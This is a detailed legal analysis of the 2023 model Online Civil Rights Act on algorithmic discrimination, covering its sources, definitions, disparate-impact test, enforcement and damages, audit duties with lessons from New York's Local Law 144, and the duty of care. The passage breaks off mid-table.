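# The Online Civil Rights Act, a model bill on algorithmic discrimination

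## Where the model bill came from and what it covers

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a model bill on algorithmic discrimination, for the US Congress. A model bill is draft legislation from an outside group, which lawmakers may copy, adapt or ignore. Nobody in Congress introduced this one as it stands. The Committee is a nonpartisan non-profit founded in 1963, when President John F. Kennedy asked for a body to mobilise leading lawyers for the civil rights movement. It released the text on 20 December 2023, according to its dated press list (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2023). Tech Policy Press' tracker entry, *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), gives 15 December, but the Committee is the better authority on its own release.

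The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said in its announcement that the United States had no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence and no federal privacy law governing the data these systems use. President Biden had recently issued an executive order on AI, and the Committee wanted Congress to write many of the order's principles on bias and accountability into law. Damon Hewitt, the Committee's president, said legislators could adopt the text "in whole, or at least in part".

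Six weeks earlier, on 8 November, Hewitt had taken part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of nine closed-door sessions that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators convened that autumn. Hewitt's session, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law counts as the fifth, was about elections and democracy. *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023) describes a lawsuit against two men who sent 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to frighten them out of voting by mail. Distributing the calls cost only $1,000, and Hewitt argued that generative AI would make such schemes easier and more convincing. The statement ends with five principles for legislation: a ban on discrimination that covers algorithms, evaluation before and after deployment, a duty of care, transparency, and data protection.

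All five are in the model bill. *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act* (Miller, 2024) describes the bill as an attempt to act on what the Committee had brought to the Capitol. The dates suggest a slightly different sequence, because six weeks is very little time to write thirty pages that draw on half a dozen other bills. Hewitt was probably summarising a draft already under way, a good part of which was more than four years old.

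### The bills behind it

The advocacy group Free Press Action and the Committee released *The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (2019) on 11 March 2019, the date on Free Press Action's announcement (2019). The privacy bill would have regulated the processing of personal information, and its third section would have banned processing that discriminates in housing, employment, credit, insurance or education. The drafters based that section on the Fair Housing Act and similar federal statutes, according to the accompanying *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* (2019).

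Much of the 2019 text reappears in 2023. The statement of purposes opens in nearly the same words. The test for disparate impact (an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it) has much the same shifting burden of proof. It also keeps the presumption that a machine-learning system can't usefully be split into components, so a complainant may challenge the system as a whole. The section on deceiving voters carries over too. The main change is that most of a company's duties now arise from using an algorithm in an important area of life, rather than from handling personal information.

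When two House members introduced a privacy bill in November 2019, Free Press Action's *The Eshoo-Lofgren Online Privacy Act Recognizes That Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights* (2019) described the earlier draft as a previous response to the same problems.

Much of the model bill's wording, though, comes from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA, or H.R. 8152), a bipartisan House bill. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53–2 to send ADPPA to the full House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), but the full House never voted on it. The Lawyers' Committee acknowledges modifying ADPPA. The model bill's definitions of consent and of de-identified data match the text in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) almost line for line, as do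 its exception for self-testing and the first half of its definition of "covered algorithm". The model bill also keeps "covered entity", ADPPA's term for the businesses it would have regulated, in several places but never defines it.

One important change from ADPPA is in the definition of an algorithm. ADPPA covered processes that made or assisted decisions "with respect to covered data", meaning personal data with certain exclusions, such as information that an employer collects from job applicants solely for hiring. As written, it could therefore have exempted an employer that ranked CVs by machine from all of its algorithm provisions. The model bill keeps this exclusion for its data rules but defines an algorithm by the kind of action at stake, which closes the gap. It would also require at least a preliminary impact assessment from every deployer, while ADPPA would have required yearly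 assessments from large data holders only.

The other sources are harder to trace because the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in its summary of the bill, lists four more proposals without linking them to specific clauses. The clearest resemblance is to the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), which would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to require impact assessments of automated decision systems. According to OODA Loop's *New Bill Would Give the Government Oversight of Critical AI Use Cases* (2023), the FTC would also publish an anonymised annual report and create a repository for consumers and advocates. Section 403 of the model bill provides for both.

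The 2021 U.S. House version of the *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* aimed to stop online platforms from using personal information in discriminatory algorithms. The model bill shares that aim and covers systems that rank or recommend information, but ADPPA also covered ranking, so the drafters could have taken the ranking coverage from either bill. The list ends with California's Assembly Bill 331 and the District of Columbia's Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, and the Committee does not identify what it took from them.

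### The six titles

After its purposes and definitions, the Online Civil Rights Act has six titles:

- Title I, on civil rights, would ban discriminatory algorithms, require evaluations before deployment and yearly assessments afterwards, and forbid the use of algorithms to deceive or intimidate voters.
- Title II would impose a duty of care: algorithms must be safe and effective. It also covers internal governance, contracts between developers and deployers, human alternatives, appeals and whistleblowers.
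- Title III would limit the collection of personal data, require companies to secure it, and let people see, correct, delete and export it.
- Title IV would require public disclosures, short notices, explanations of certain decisions and labels on AI-generated content.
- Title V would let the FTC, the states and individuals enforce the Act. It would also remove, for generative AI, most of the protection that online services have under Section 230, the federal law that limits their liability for content from others.
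- Title VI would create federal jobs in algorithm auditing and let the FTC hire up to 500 more people.

### What counts as a covered algorithm, and who answers for it

Nearly all of this depends on four definitions in Section 2 of the model bill.

The bill defines a *covered algorithm* by its technique and its function. It must be a computational process that relies on artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing or another computing technique "of similar or greater complexity", or a deterministic process (one that always gives the same output for the same input) "derived from" such a process. It must also do at least one of four things with respect to a consequential action: create or help create a product or information; promote, recommend, rank or otherwise affect the display or delivery of material information; make a decision; or facilitate a human decision.

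A *consequential action* is an act likely to have, or contribute to, a material effect in any of the areas the bill lists. The effect may be on the area's impact, on access or eligibility, or on cost, terms or conditions. The areas are employment, education, housing, essential utilities, health care, credit and banking, insurance, criminal justice (along with immigration enforcement, border control and child protective services), legal services, elections, government benefits and services, and public accommodations, which are broadly businesses and facilities open to the public. The FTC could add other services or opportunities with a comparable effect on people's lives.

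The list also includes "abnormally dangerous activities", roughly those with a foreseeable and highly significant risk of harm. This extends the bill well beyond the usual scope of civil rights law. For example, an algorithm that controls blasting at a quarry doesn't decide anyone's access to anything and has no obvious connection with race or sex. It could still count, because the definition covers acts that affect the *impact* of a listed activity. The duties to evaluate the system for harm and keep it safe would then apply even if no one suspected it of discriminating.

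A *developer* is any person that designs, codes, customises, produces or substantially modifies a covered algorithm, whether for its own use or for someone else's. A *deployer* is any person that uses a covered algorithm. The same company can be both. Both definitions exclude "an individual acting in a non-commercial context", a phrase from ADPPA.

### Hard cases

An employer that pastes fifty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten is a deployer, because the chatbot uses machine learning to rank candidates and hiring is on the list. This is true even if a manager makes the final choice, since the bill also covers tools that facilitate a human decision.

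The chatbot company's position is less clear. It designed the process, and the definition of developer does not require that it foresaw this use. On a literal reading of the definition, one employer's prompt makes the company a developer, and Section 203 would require it to have a written contract with that employer, including instructions for deployment. The company could answer that it offered a writing assistant, not a hiring tool. Section 201(e) gives this answer some support because it forbids developers only from *knowingly* offering an algorithm for uses outside those in its pre-deployment evaluation. The answer would be much weaker if the company advertised the chatbot to recruiters. The employer might also become a developer. In the definition, "substantially" qualifies "modifies" but not "customizes", so saved instructions on how to weigh degrees against experience may be enough.

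The bill does not cover a letting agency's spreadsheet that rejects everyone who earns less than three times the rent. The spreadsheet uses computation to make decisions about housing, but it is far less complex than machine learning. The agency could be held responsible for unequal results only under other laws. Slightly more complex tools are harder to classify because the bill does not define machine learning. Some people consider a regression simple enough to run in a spreadsheet to be machine learning, while others consider it ordinary statistics.

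Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model on past loans and turns the result into a fixed scorecard that gives points for years in a job and for savings. The scorecard may be as simple as the letting agency's rule, but the bill would cover it because the bank derived it from a machine-learning process. ADPPA's definition had no such clause, so a lender could train a model, print out the weights and say that it was only using a checklist. The bill sets no limit, however, on how indirect the derivation can be. If a loan officer studies the scorecard and then types a looser rule of thumb into a spreadsheet, it is unclear whether that rule is derived in the bill's sense. An outsider who sees only the points also cannot tell where they came from.

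A more serious gap is that the bill may not cover a police department that uses a vendor's risk tool. The list names risk assessments and predictive policing, and the vendor is plainly a developer. But a deployer has to be a "person", and the bill never defines that word. There is decent evidence that the drafters meant to include public agencies. The 2019 draft and ADPPA both expressly excluded governments, and the 2023 text has no such exclusion. Section 402 would also require a deployer to explain, on request, how its algorithm affected someone in matters such as arrest, bail, sentencing or the loss of government benefits, and public bodies handle most of these.

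Section 203(d), however, suggests that government agencies are not deployers. It extends a developer's duties towards deployers to any government entity the developer serves, "solely for the purposes of this section". That provision would be unnecessary if agencies were already deployers, and "solely" implies that they are not deployers elsewhere in the bill. On that reading, the vendor would keep its own duties, but nobody would have to assess each year what the tool did in that city, or give an explanation to the people it scored. If the department wrote its own software, the bill would not cover it at all. It is more sensible to read the bill as including agencies, because otherwise hardly anyone would have to obey a large part of Section 402. A legislator who copied the bill would still do well to define "person".

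Last, a woman who rents out one flat uses an online screening score to choose her tenant. She is a deployer, because rental housing is on the list and charging rent looks commercial on any ordinary reading, although the model bill does not define "commercial". A later bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), defines a "commercial act" as one done for money or other valuable consideration. The 2019 draft would probably have left her out, because it excluded individuals whose business was small.

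The 2023 text defines a "large business" as one with at least $250 million in annual revenue, a material effect on at least a million people, or personal data on more than five million. Large businesses have extra duties and shorter deadlines, but the category doesn't exempt smaller ones. Because losing a home to a bad score is more than a trivial harm, a landlord would have to hire an independent auditor before using a tenant-screening score, and again in any year when it might plausibly have hurt someone. She could argue that the screening company "uses" the algorithm and that she only reads a number, but the number exists to help her decide. She would have a much better claim to the non-commercial exception if she lent the flat to a cousin for free.

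## The ban on discrimination and who could enforce it

Section 101 would bar developers and deployers from offering, licensing or using a covered algorithm in a way that discriminates or has a disparate impact. The ban also extends to any conduct that "otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment" of opportunities, services or goods. A covered algorithm is, roughly, a machine-learning system that plays a part in an important decision. A lender whose model takes religion as an input discriminates in the ordinary sense. If the model doesn't use religion but turns down far more Muslims than Christians, it may cause a disparate impact. The quoted phrase is a catch-all that probably adds little. For example, a voice-operated benefits line that can't recognize deaf callers' speech would deny them equal enjoyment, but it would also have a disparate impact.

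The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's list of protected characteristics includes all seven grounds in the Fair Housing Act, which HUD (2026), the federal housing department, gives as race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The list counts sexual orientation and gender identity as part of sex. It also covers ethnicity, biometric information, limited English proficiency, and both the source and the level of a person's income. The protection for income level still lets a landlord check that an applicant can afford the flat, but a tool that prefers the richer of two applicants who can both afford it might need a justification.

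Section 101's list of protected traits omits age. A hiring tool that marked down everyone over 50 would not violate the section, though the employer would still be subject to the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The omission looks like an oversight, since the list is broad enough to include income level, and later bills revised the list.

The section exempts private clubs. It also exempts algorithms that a company uses solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to widen its pool of applicants, participants or customers in order "to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination". Without the self-testing exception, a company could break the law if it ran its tool on trial data and the results showed a disparity.

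### How a gap becomes a violation

Suppose a property company uses a machine-learning tool to screen 10,000 rental applicants, 5,000 from each of two racial groups. The tool approves 80% of applicants from one group (4,000) and 60% from the other (3,000).

A complainant would start by showing this differential effect, for which the bill sets no numerical threshold. Federal employment guidelines have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool fails that test, because 60 is 75% of 80. A far smaller gap might be enough under the model bill. With 5,000 people in each group, a difference of about 1.6 percentage points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

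Even a large gap can be hard to prove because landlords seldom record race. Statisticians often estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the FTC criticizes this method as error-prone in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

The complainant must also tie the gap to the tool, and on this point the bill departs from existing law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, traces how the test developed under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law unintentionally by requiring a diploma or a test score that had little to do with the job. In *Wards Cove*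 (1989), the Court required plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice behind a disparity. Congress overrode another part of that decision in 1991 but kept this requirement. A Title VII plaintiff may challenge a whole decision process only after showing that its elements can't be separated.

The model bill reverses that burden. A court would presume that the algorithm is inseparable unless the company proved otherwise by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). This makes sense when a model has hundreds of interacting inputs and the applicant has never seen it. The presumption is harsher on a company whose system is just a learned score followed by a separate check for past evictions, but that company has the code and can show where one part ends and the other begins.

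Next, the property company would have to show that the tool is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory" interest, a phrase from HUD's 2013 rule on the Fair Housing Act. Collecting rent is plainly such an interest. Necessity is harder to prove, and the company would lose at this step if it had no evidence that the tool predicts who will pay.

If it succeeded, the complainant could still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same interest with less differential effect. Suppose an equally accurate tool would approve 80% of the first group and 72% of the second. It would approve 600 more people and cut the gap from 20 points to 8, so the property company would be liable. If no such alternative existed, the 20-point gap would be lawful.

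At this stage, a Title VII plaintiff has to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, while the model bill requires only that an alternative could have worked. The Office of Legal Counsel also reads Title VII as requiring the alternative to be *equally effective*, a requirement the model bill doesn't state. If the fairer tool let in slightly more tenants who defaulted, a court would have to decide how much accuracy the company must give up, with no guidance from the bill's text.

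Who may sue under existing law also varies by sector. Private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, but with "safeguards" against abusive cases, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). Title VI covers federally funded programmes, such as most schools and hospitals, but the Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under it only over intentional discrimination. The model bill would apply one test in every area it lists and let anyone affected sue.

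### Who could sue, and for how much

Section 501 would treat a violation of the Act as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could therefore investigate, go to court and seek civil penalties for knowing violations. But it would have only its usual jurisdiction, which largely excludes banks, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers and most non-profits. The FTC therefore couldn't sue a bank over its lending algorithms, even though the Act covers such algorithms. Section 501 does refer to exceptions in "paragraphs (3), (4), and (5)", but those paragraphs don't exist. The drafters probably copied the sentence from another bill without the exceptions. Later bills handled the FTC's jurisdiction differently.

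Section 502 would let state attorneys general sue any developer or deployer in federal court. They could seek injunctions, compensation for residents, and civil penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4% of the defendant's average annual revenue over three years, whichever is greater.

Section 503 would let individuals and classes sue in any competent state or federal court. A court could award plaintiffs three times their actual losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Plaintiffs would first have to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to say whether they will join the case but could not block it. The bill would also void any agreement, signed before a dispute arose, to go to arbitration or give up a class action. Without that clause, the property company could put both terms in its application form, and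 its 600 applicants would have to bring their claims individually in private arbitration.

The bill does not define a "violation", and in the screening example nearly everything depends on it:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total at $15,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The company's use of the tool as a whole | 1 | $15,000 |
| Each extra person the fairer tool would have approved | 600 | $9 million |
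| Each refusal in the disadvantaged group | 2,000 | $30 million |
| Each member of that group whom the tool scored | 5,000 | $75 million |

The refusals could arguably count as one violation, since a disparate impact exists only in the pattern. In a private suit, though, counting injured people seems more natural. That suggests counting the 600, assuming the fairer tool would have refused the other 1,400 anyway. An applicant who wasted $400 in fees could then claim $15,000, because the flat sum exceeds treble damages until actual losses pass $5,000. The total could also grow if the company had skipped its audit or failed to give a required notice, since each failure is arguably a separate violation.

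The revenue alternative sets a minimum for state penalties. If the company's annual revenue averages $100 million, a state could seek $4 million even if the court found only one violation. With 600 violations, the percentage would increase the penalty only if the company's average annual revenue were above $225 million.

### Deceiving voters, and content from generative AI

Section 103 would bar developers and deployers from using a covered algorithm to deprive people of their vote by intentional deception, threats or intimidation. Section 101 does not require intent. Section 103 covers lies about when, where and how to vote, who is eligible, how officials count ballots and who has endorsed whom. It also protects election workers and people who campaign for a candidate.

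The bill would probably not have covered the 85,000 robocalls that Hewitt described to senators. Miller reports that Hewitt called the technology behind them "primitive", and an ordinary recording sent by an autodialler involves nothing like machine learning. The bill is a much better fit for the calls in early 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice to keep New Hampshire Democrats from the polls. Even then, an activist who made such calls alone and for no money could argue that the bill's non-commercial exception applies, which is a serious gap for an election offence.

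Section 504 would remove online services' Section 230 protection in claims over content made with generative AI, including claims unrelated to civil rights. It would keep the separate protection for good-faith content moderation. The section creates no new offence, but a chatbot company sued for libel would have to defend the case on its merits. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed much the same in their own bill.

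However, its wording is loose. It applies when "the provider or user" of a service used generative AI, so a discussion forum might lose its protection just because one user posted something a chatbot wrote. The summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes a narrower rule for those who themselves offer or use generative AI.

### Whether existing law is enough

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for state legislators, has a rival model bill, the *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act*. It would declare that a state's existing discrimination laws apply whatever tool a person uses, and would leave protected groups, burdens of proof and remedies unchanged. ALEC first circulated it as a draft, and *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) presents it among the group's model policies. Morabito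 argues that special rules for "consequential decisions" burden small firms with compliance costs that large firms can easily afford, and cites Colorado, whose legislators passed such a law in 2024 and were soon trying to amend it.

This is partly right. Discrimination by software is already illegal where the same act by a person would be, and the property company could face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act today. But ALEC's text protects the firm that built the tool unless it intentionally took part in the discrimination or knowingly helped. The builder is usually the only party that could have found the fairer version, and this safe harbour gives it an incentive not to look. Existing law also doesn't generally require anyone to test a tool before using it, and federal agencies have been enforcing that law more narrowly.

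### The quota objection and the federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department dropped its rule for federally funded programmes that December, and HUD proposed removing its Fair Housing Act rule in January 2026. Credit rules changed in July, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized*, and the Education Department rescinded its standard for schools the same month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the FTC announced that it would not bring disparate-impact claims in any context. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines.

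Behind all this is the old argument that if a company is liable whenever its results differ by race, its safest course is to make them match, which it can do only by taking race into account. The FTC adds that almost every practice affects some group more than another, so nobody can be sure of complying. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional for this reason. In its view, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff must prove both that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. The model bill conflicts with each of these points. Three days later, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) also concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination.

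The screening example shows the limits of the argument. The property company has to compare two equally accurate tools and choose the one that refuses fewer people. It doesn't have to approve anyone because of race, and the first group's approval rate stays at 80%. But if the company has only 5,000 flats, the 600 newly approved applicants will compete for them with everyone else, and some people in the first group will lose out. The Office of Legal Counsel would call the company's choice discrimination, because it holds that even race-neutral steps count if their purpose is to change the racial balance. The Supreme Court left more room in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' exam after white candidates had done best, but it also accepted that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to everyone. Choosing between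 tools before using either looks much more like designing a test than throwing out its results.

The FTC argues that courts can already uncover hidden motives through ordinary discrimination claims. Those claims work less well for software, because a model can learn from postcodes and payment histories to reject one group more often even when everyone who built and bought it acted in good faith. Civil rights advocates see this as the reason for disparate-impact law, which Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* defends as a tool against policies that are neutral on their face. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, also pointed to "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools when she opposed the agency's new enforcement plan, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The death of disparate impact*. The worry about quotas is stronger against the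 model bill than against Title VII, because a company would face large damages with no threshold below which it could feel safe. A modest threshold would address much of that worry.

The statutes remain in force despite the agencies' retreat. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that agencies cannot undo a statute, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ concludes Title VII disparate impact liability is unconstitutional* says private claims under Title VII remain available unless courts rule otherwise. But the retreat does make the FTC look like a poor choice of lead enforcer for the model bill. Congress could give the FTC the authority it says it lacks, but the agency also believes that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional. For now, enforcing such liability under the bill would depend on the states and private plaintiffs.

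### Widening the pool

The exception for diversifying a pool could conflict with the same constitutional doctrine. In August HUD (2026) proposed to delete an "affirmative action" clause from its rules for funding recipients. HUD objected that the clause allowed and sometimes obliged recipients to use race without requiring a compelling interest or a narrowly tailored remedy. The model bill's exception doesn't require either one.

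The exception is easier to defend than HUD's clause because it does not require anyone to do anything. It also removes liability only under Section 101, so an employer that preferred one race in hiring would still violate Title VII. The exception would cover an algorithm that shows a job advert to more women, but not one that ranks women higher, because only the first widens the pool. This distinction is harder to draw for customers, since a bank that "expands its customer pool" may simply be approving loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has already raised equal-protection concerns about for-profit credit programmes that depend on race or sex. If a court struck down the exception, the bill's severability clause would preserve the rest of Section 101.

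### Damages and the incentive to sue

With $15,000 per violation, no cap and no ban on class actions, lawyers would have good reason to look for disparities. Even a company with a decent defence might settle rather than risk $30 million. Other federal laws limit damages much more tightly. A worker who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get back pay but no compensatory or punitive damages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act caps punitive damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

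The argument for a fixed sum is that hardly anyone will sue over a $400 loss, especially if they need a statistician to prove it. Courts would also have some discretion, since Section 503 provides that they "may" award these amounts. But judges can't use that discretion predictably without knowing what counts as one violation. If Congress counted one violation per injured person and capped the total for a class, applicants would still have a reason to sue, and the property company could work out how much it might have to pay.

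## Audits, the duty of care and disclosure

An applicant who sues over a tenant-screening tool may need evidence that a fairer version would have worked. Section 102 would require the companies behind the tool to examine whether such a version would work before the tool goes into use.

Developers and deployers would begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which the company itself decides whether it is plausible that using the algorithm "may result in a harm". If it decides harm is not plausible, it records a finding of no plausible impact and can go ahead. If harm is plausible, it must hire an independent auditor for a full pre-deployment evaluation. The same steps apply whenever a company makes a material change to an algorithm already in use.

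A developer's auditor would study the algorithm's design, training data and test results, including whether the developer tested it on enough people from the groups it is likely to affect. The audit report must also describe what the developer did to find a less discriminatory alternative, which the rejected applicant needs to know. A deployer's auditor would study what data the property company will feed into the same tool, what its scores will decide and whom they might hurt.

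Each year the deployer must then consider whether it is plausible that the algorithm caused harm over the past twelve months. If it is, an independent auditor carries out an impact assessment, which covers any disparities between groups and, where known, their cause. The deployer sends a summary to the developer within 30 days. Once a year the developer must review the summaries from all its customers, compare the algorithm's performance in use with its performance in testing, and decide whether to modify it. The developer can do this review without an auditor, but it may be the most valuable step, because summaries from two hundred landlords could reveal a disparity that doesn't show up in one landlord's records.

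Companies must file full evaluations, assessments and reviews with the FTC within 30 days and publish summaries on their websites. The summaries must omit personal data and may omit trade secrets. Companies must keep all evaluations and assessments, including preliminary ones, for at least five years. The FTC's public repository would collect the summaries, although the relevant clause mistakenly refers to summaries submitted under Section 201, which requires none.

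### Who counts as independent

The bill disqualifies an auditor who has ever been involved in using, developing, offering, licensing or deploying the algorithm. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, works for a company that uses or offers the algorithm, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in such a company.

Read literally, the bill's independence rule is too strict because it would bar an accounting firm from auditing a popular chatbot if the firm had used it to shortlist its own recruits. But the company under audit still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. The fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest in the company, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. The bill does not license auditors or limit how many years one firm can audit the same client.

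### A broad trigger in the company's own hands

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law defines *harm* as any "non-de minimis adverse effect" on an individual or group, meaning one that is more than trivial. The effect doesn't have to be unfair. If a tool correctly predicts that someone won't pay the rent, and the landlord turns them down, the tool has harmed them. Even a college that used machine learning only to award extra scholarships would plausibly harm the students it overlooked. Almost any algorithm that helps decide who gets something scarce would therefore need a full audit.

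But the company makes the first finding itself and has to file only full evaluations. A screening company that reads "harm" as "wrongful harm" could write a one-page finding of no plausible impact and keep it in its own files for five years. Outsiders could not tell this company from one that had ignored the law. The FTC could demand the finding in an investigation, and a plaintiff could get it in a lawsuit, but neither would have an obvious reason to ask for it.

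### What happened in New York

New York City already has a similar arrangement in Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

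The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test.

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched for the required documents in the autumn of 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and follow-up emails, the count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with openings in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

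These low numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer outside that count posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell from a missing audit whether the law required one.

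A longer search found more audits but a similar pattern. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

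In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 published impact ratios (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) were below the four-fifths mark. But employers have a strong reason not to publish low ratios, because anyone who wants to sue could use them as evidence. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants whose race or sex the employer had not recorded, they also found that many tools could fall below four-fifths.

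Weak enforcement explains some of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The DCWP had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Enforcement may now improve, since the DCWP has a larger budget and a commissioner who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities.

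The model bill would avoid several problems with New York's Local Law 144. It covers a tool that merely facilitates a human decision, so an employer couldn't escape the bill by claiming to give the tool's score little weight. It puts duties on developers too, whereas New York regulates only employers, whose auditors usually can't see the vendor's code or training data. Applicants could sue, which Local Law 144 doesn't allow. Mandatory filing with the FTC would make it harder to hide a bad audit.

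But a company could still avoid commissioning the audit, and the model bill would give it more reason to. The auditor's report would describe both the disparities and the alternatives, two of the main things a plaintiff has to prove. The obvious fix is to make companies file their findings of no plausible impact as well, and to publish a list of them. This would cost very little, and a reporter or competitor could then notice a tenant-screening company that had claimed its scores had no plausible impact.

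The quality of the audits is a separate problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave open how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The model bill lists many more items that a report must contain, but it doesn't specify a measure of disparity or a minimum amount of data. The FTC could add such details by rule.

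### Small deployers and the cost of audits

Section 102 has no exemption for small companies, so even a landlord who uses a score to screen tenants for a single flat would have to pay for audits. If each audit cost $5,000 and the flat brought in $18,000 a year, she would stop using the score and rely on her own judgement, which nobody audits and which could easily be more biased. One employer told the New York researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, but the researchers could not say whether such a change makes hiring fairer.

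The audit would also reveal almost nothing, because no statistical method can show whether the score favours one group when twelve people apply and one gets the flat. New York lets employers pool their data if they use the same vendor, which makes far more sense. Section 203 of the model bill already requires developers to give deployers the information they need for their evaluations, on reasonable request. Congress could also let small deployers rely on the developer's audit as long as they follow the developer's instructions. Exempting them completely would go too far, because small landlords and employers together make many decisions.

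Frequent updates could be expensive for large developers as well. The bill lets a company limit its preliminary evaluation to the effects of a material change, but makes no such allowance for the full audit that follows. A chatbot company that releases a materially different version every month could need twelve full audits a year.

### Safe and effective

The duty of care in Section 201 requires a covered algorithm to be both "safe" and "effective", and the bill sets a separate test for each.

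To meet the requirement that an algorithm be *effective*, the company must take reasonable steps to ensure that it performs as well as a competent specialist would expect, that it works as advertised, and that its data suit its purpose. A vendor that trained a tenant-screening tool only on homeowners' mortgage payments would struggle to meet the data requirement.

An algorithm is *safe* only if the company has taken reasonable measures against the harms its evaluations identified and the intended use is unlikely to violate the Act. The company must also consider withdrawing the algorithm and reasonably conclude that four conditions hold. One is that deceptive practices are unlikely. The other three closely resemble the FTC's test for unfair business practices. The FTC explained that test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and it is now in federal law at 15 U.S.C. 45(n).

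| | The FTC may call a practice unfair only if | The model bill treats an algorithm as safe only if |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, *and* | substantial harm to individuals is unlikely, *and* |
| Avoidability | consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, *and* | individuals can reasonably avoid being affected, *and* |
| Benefits | benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury | benefits to affected individuals likely outweigh their costs |

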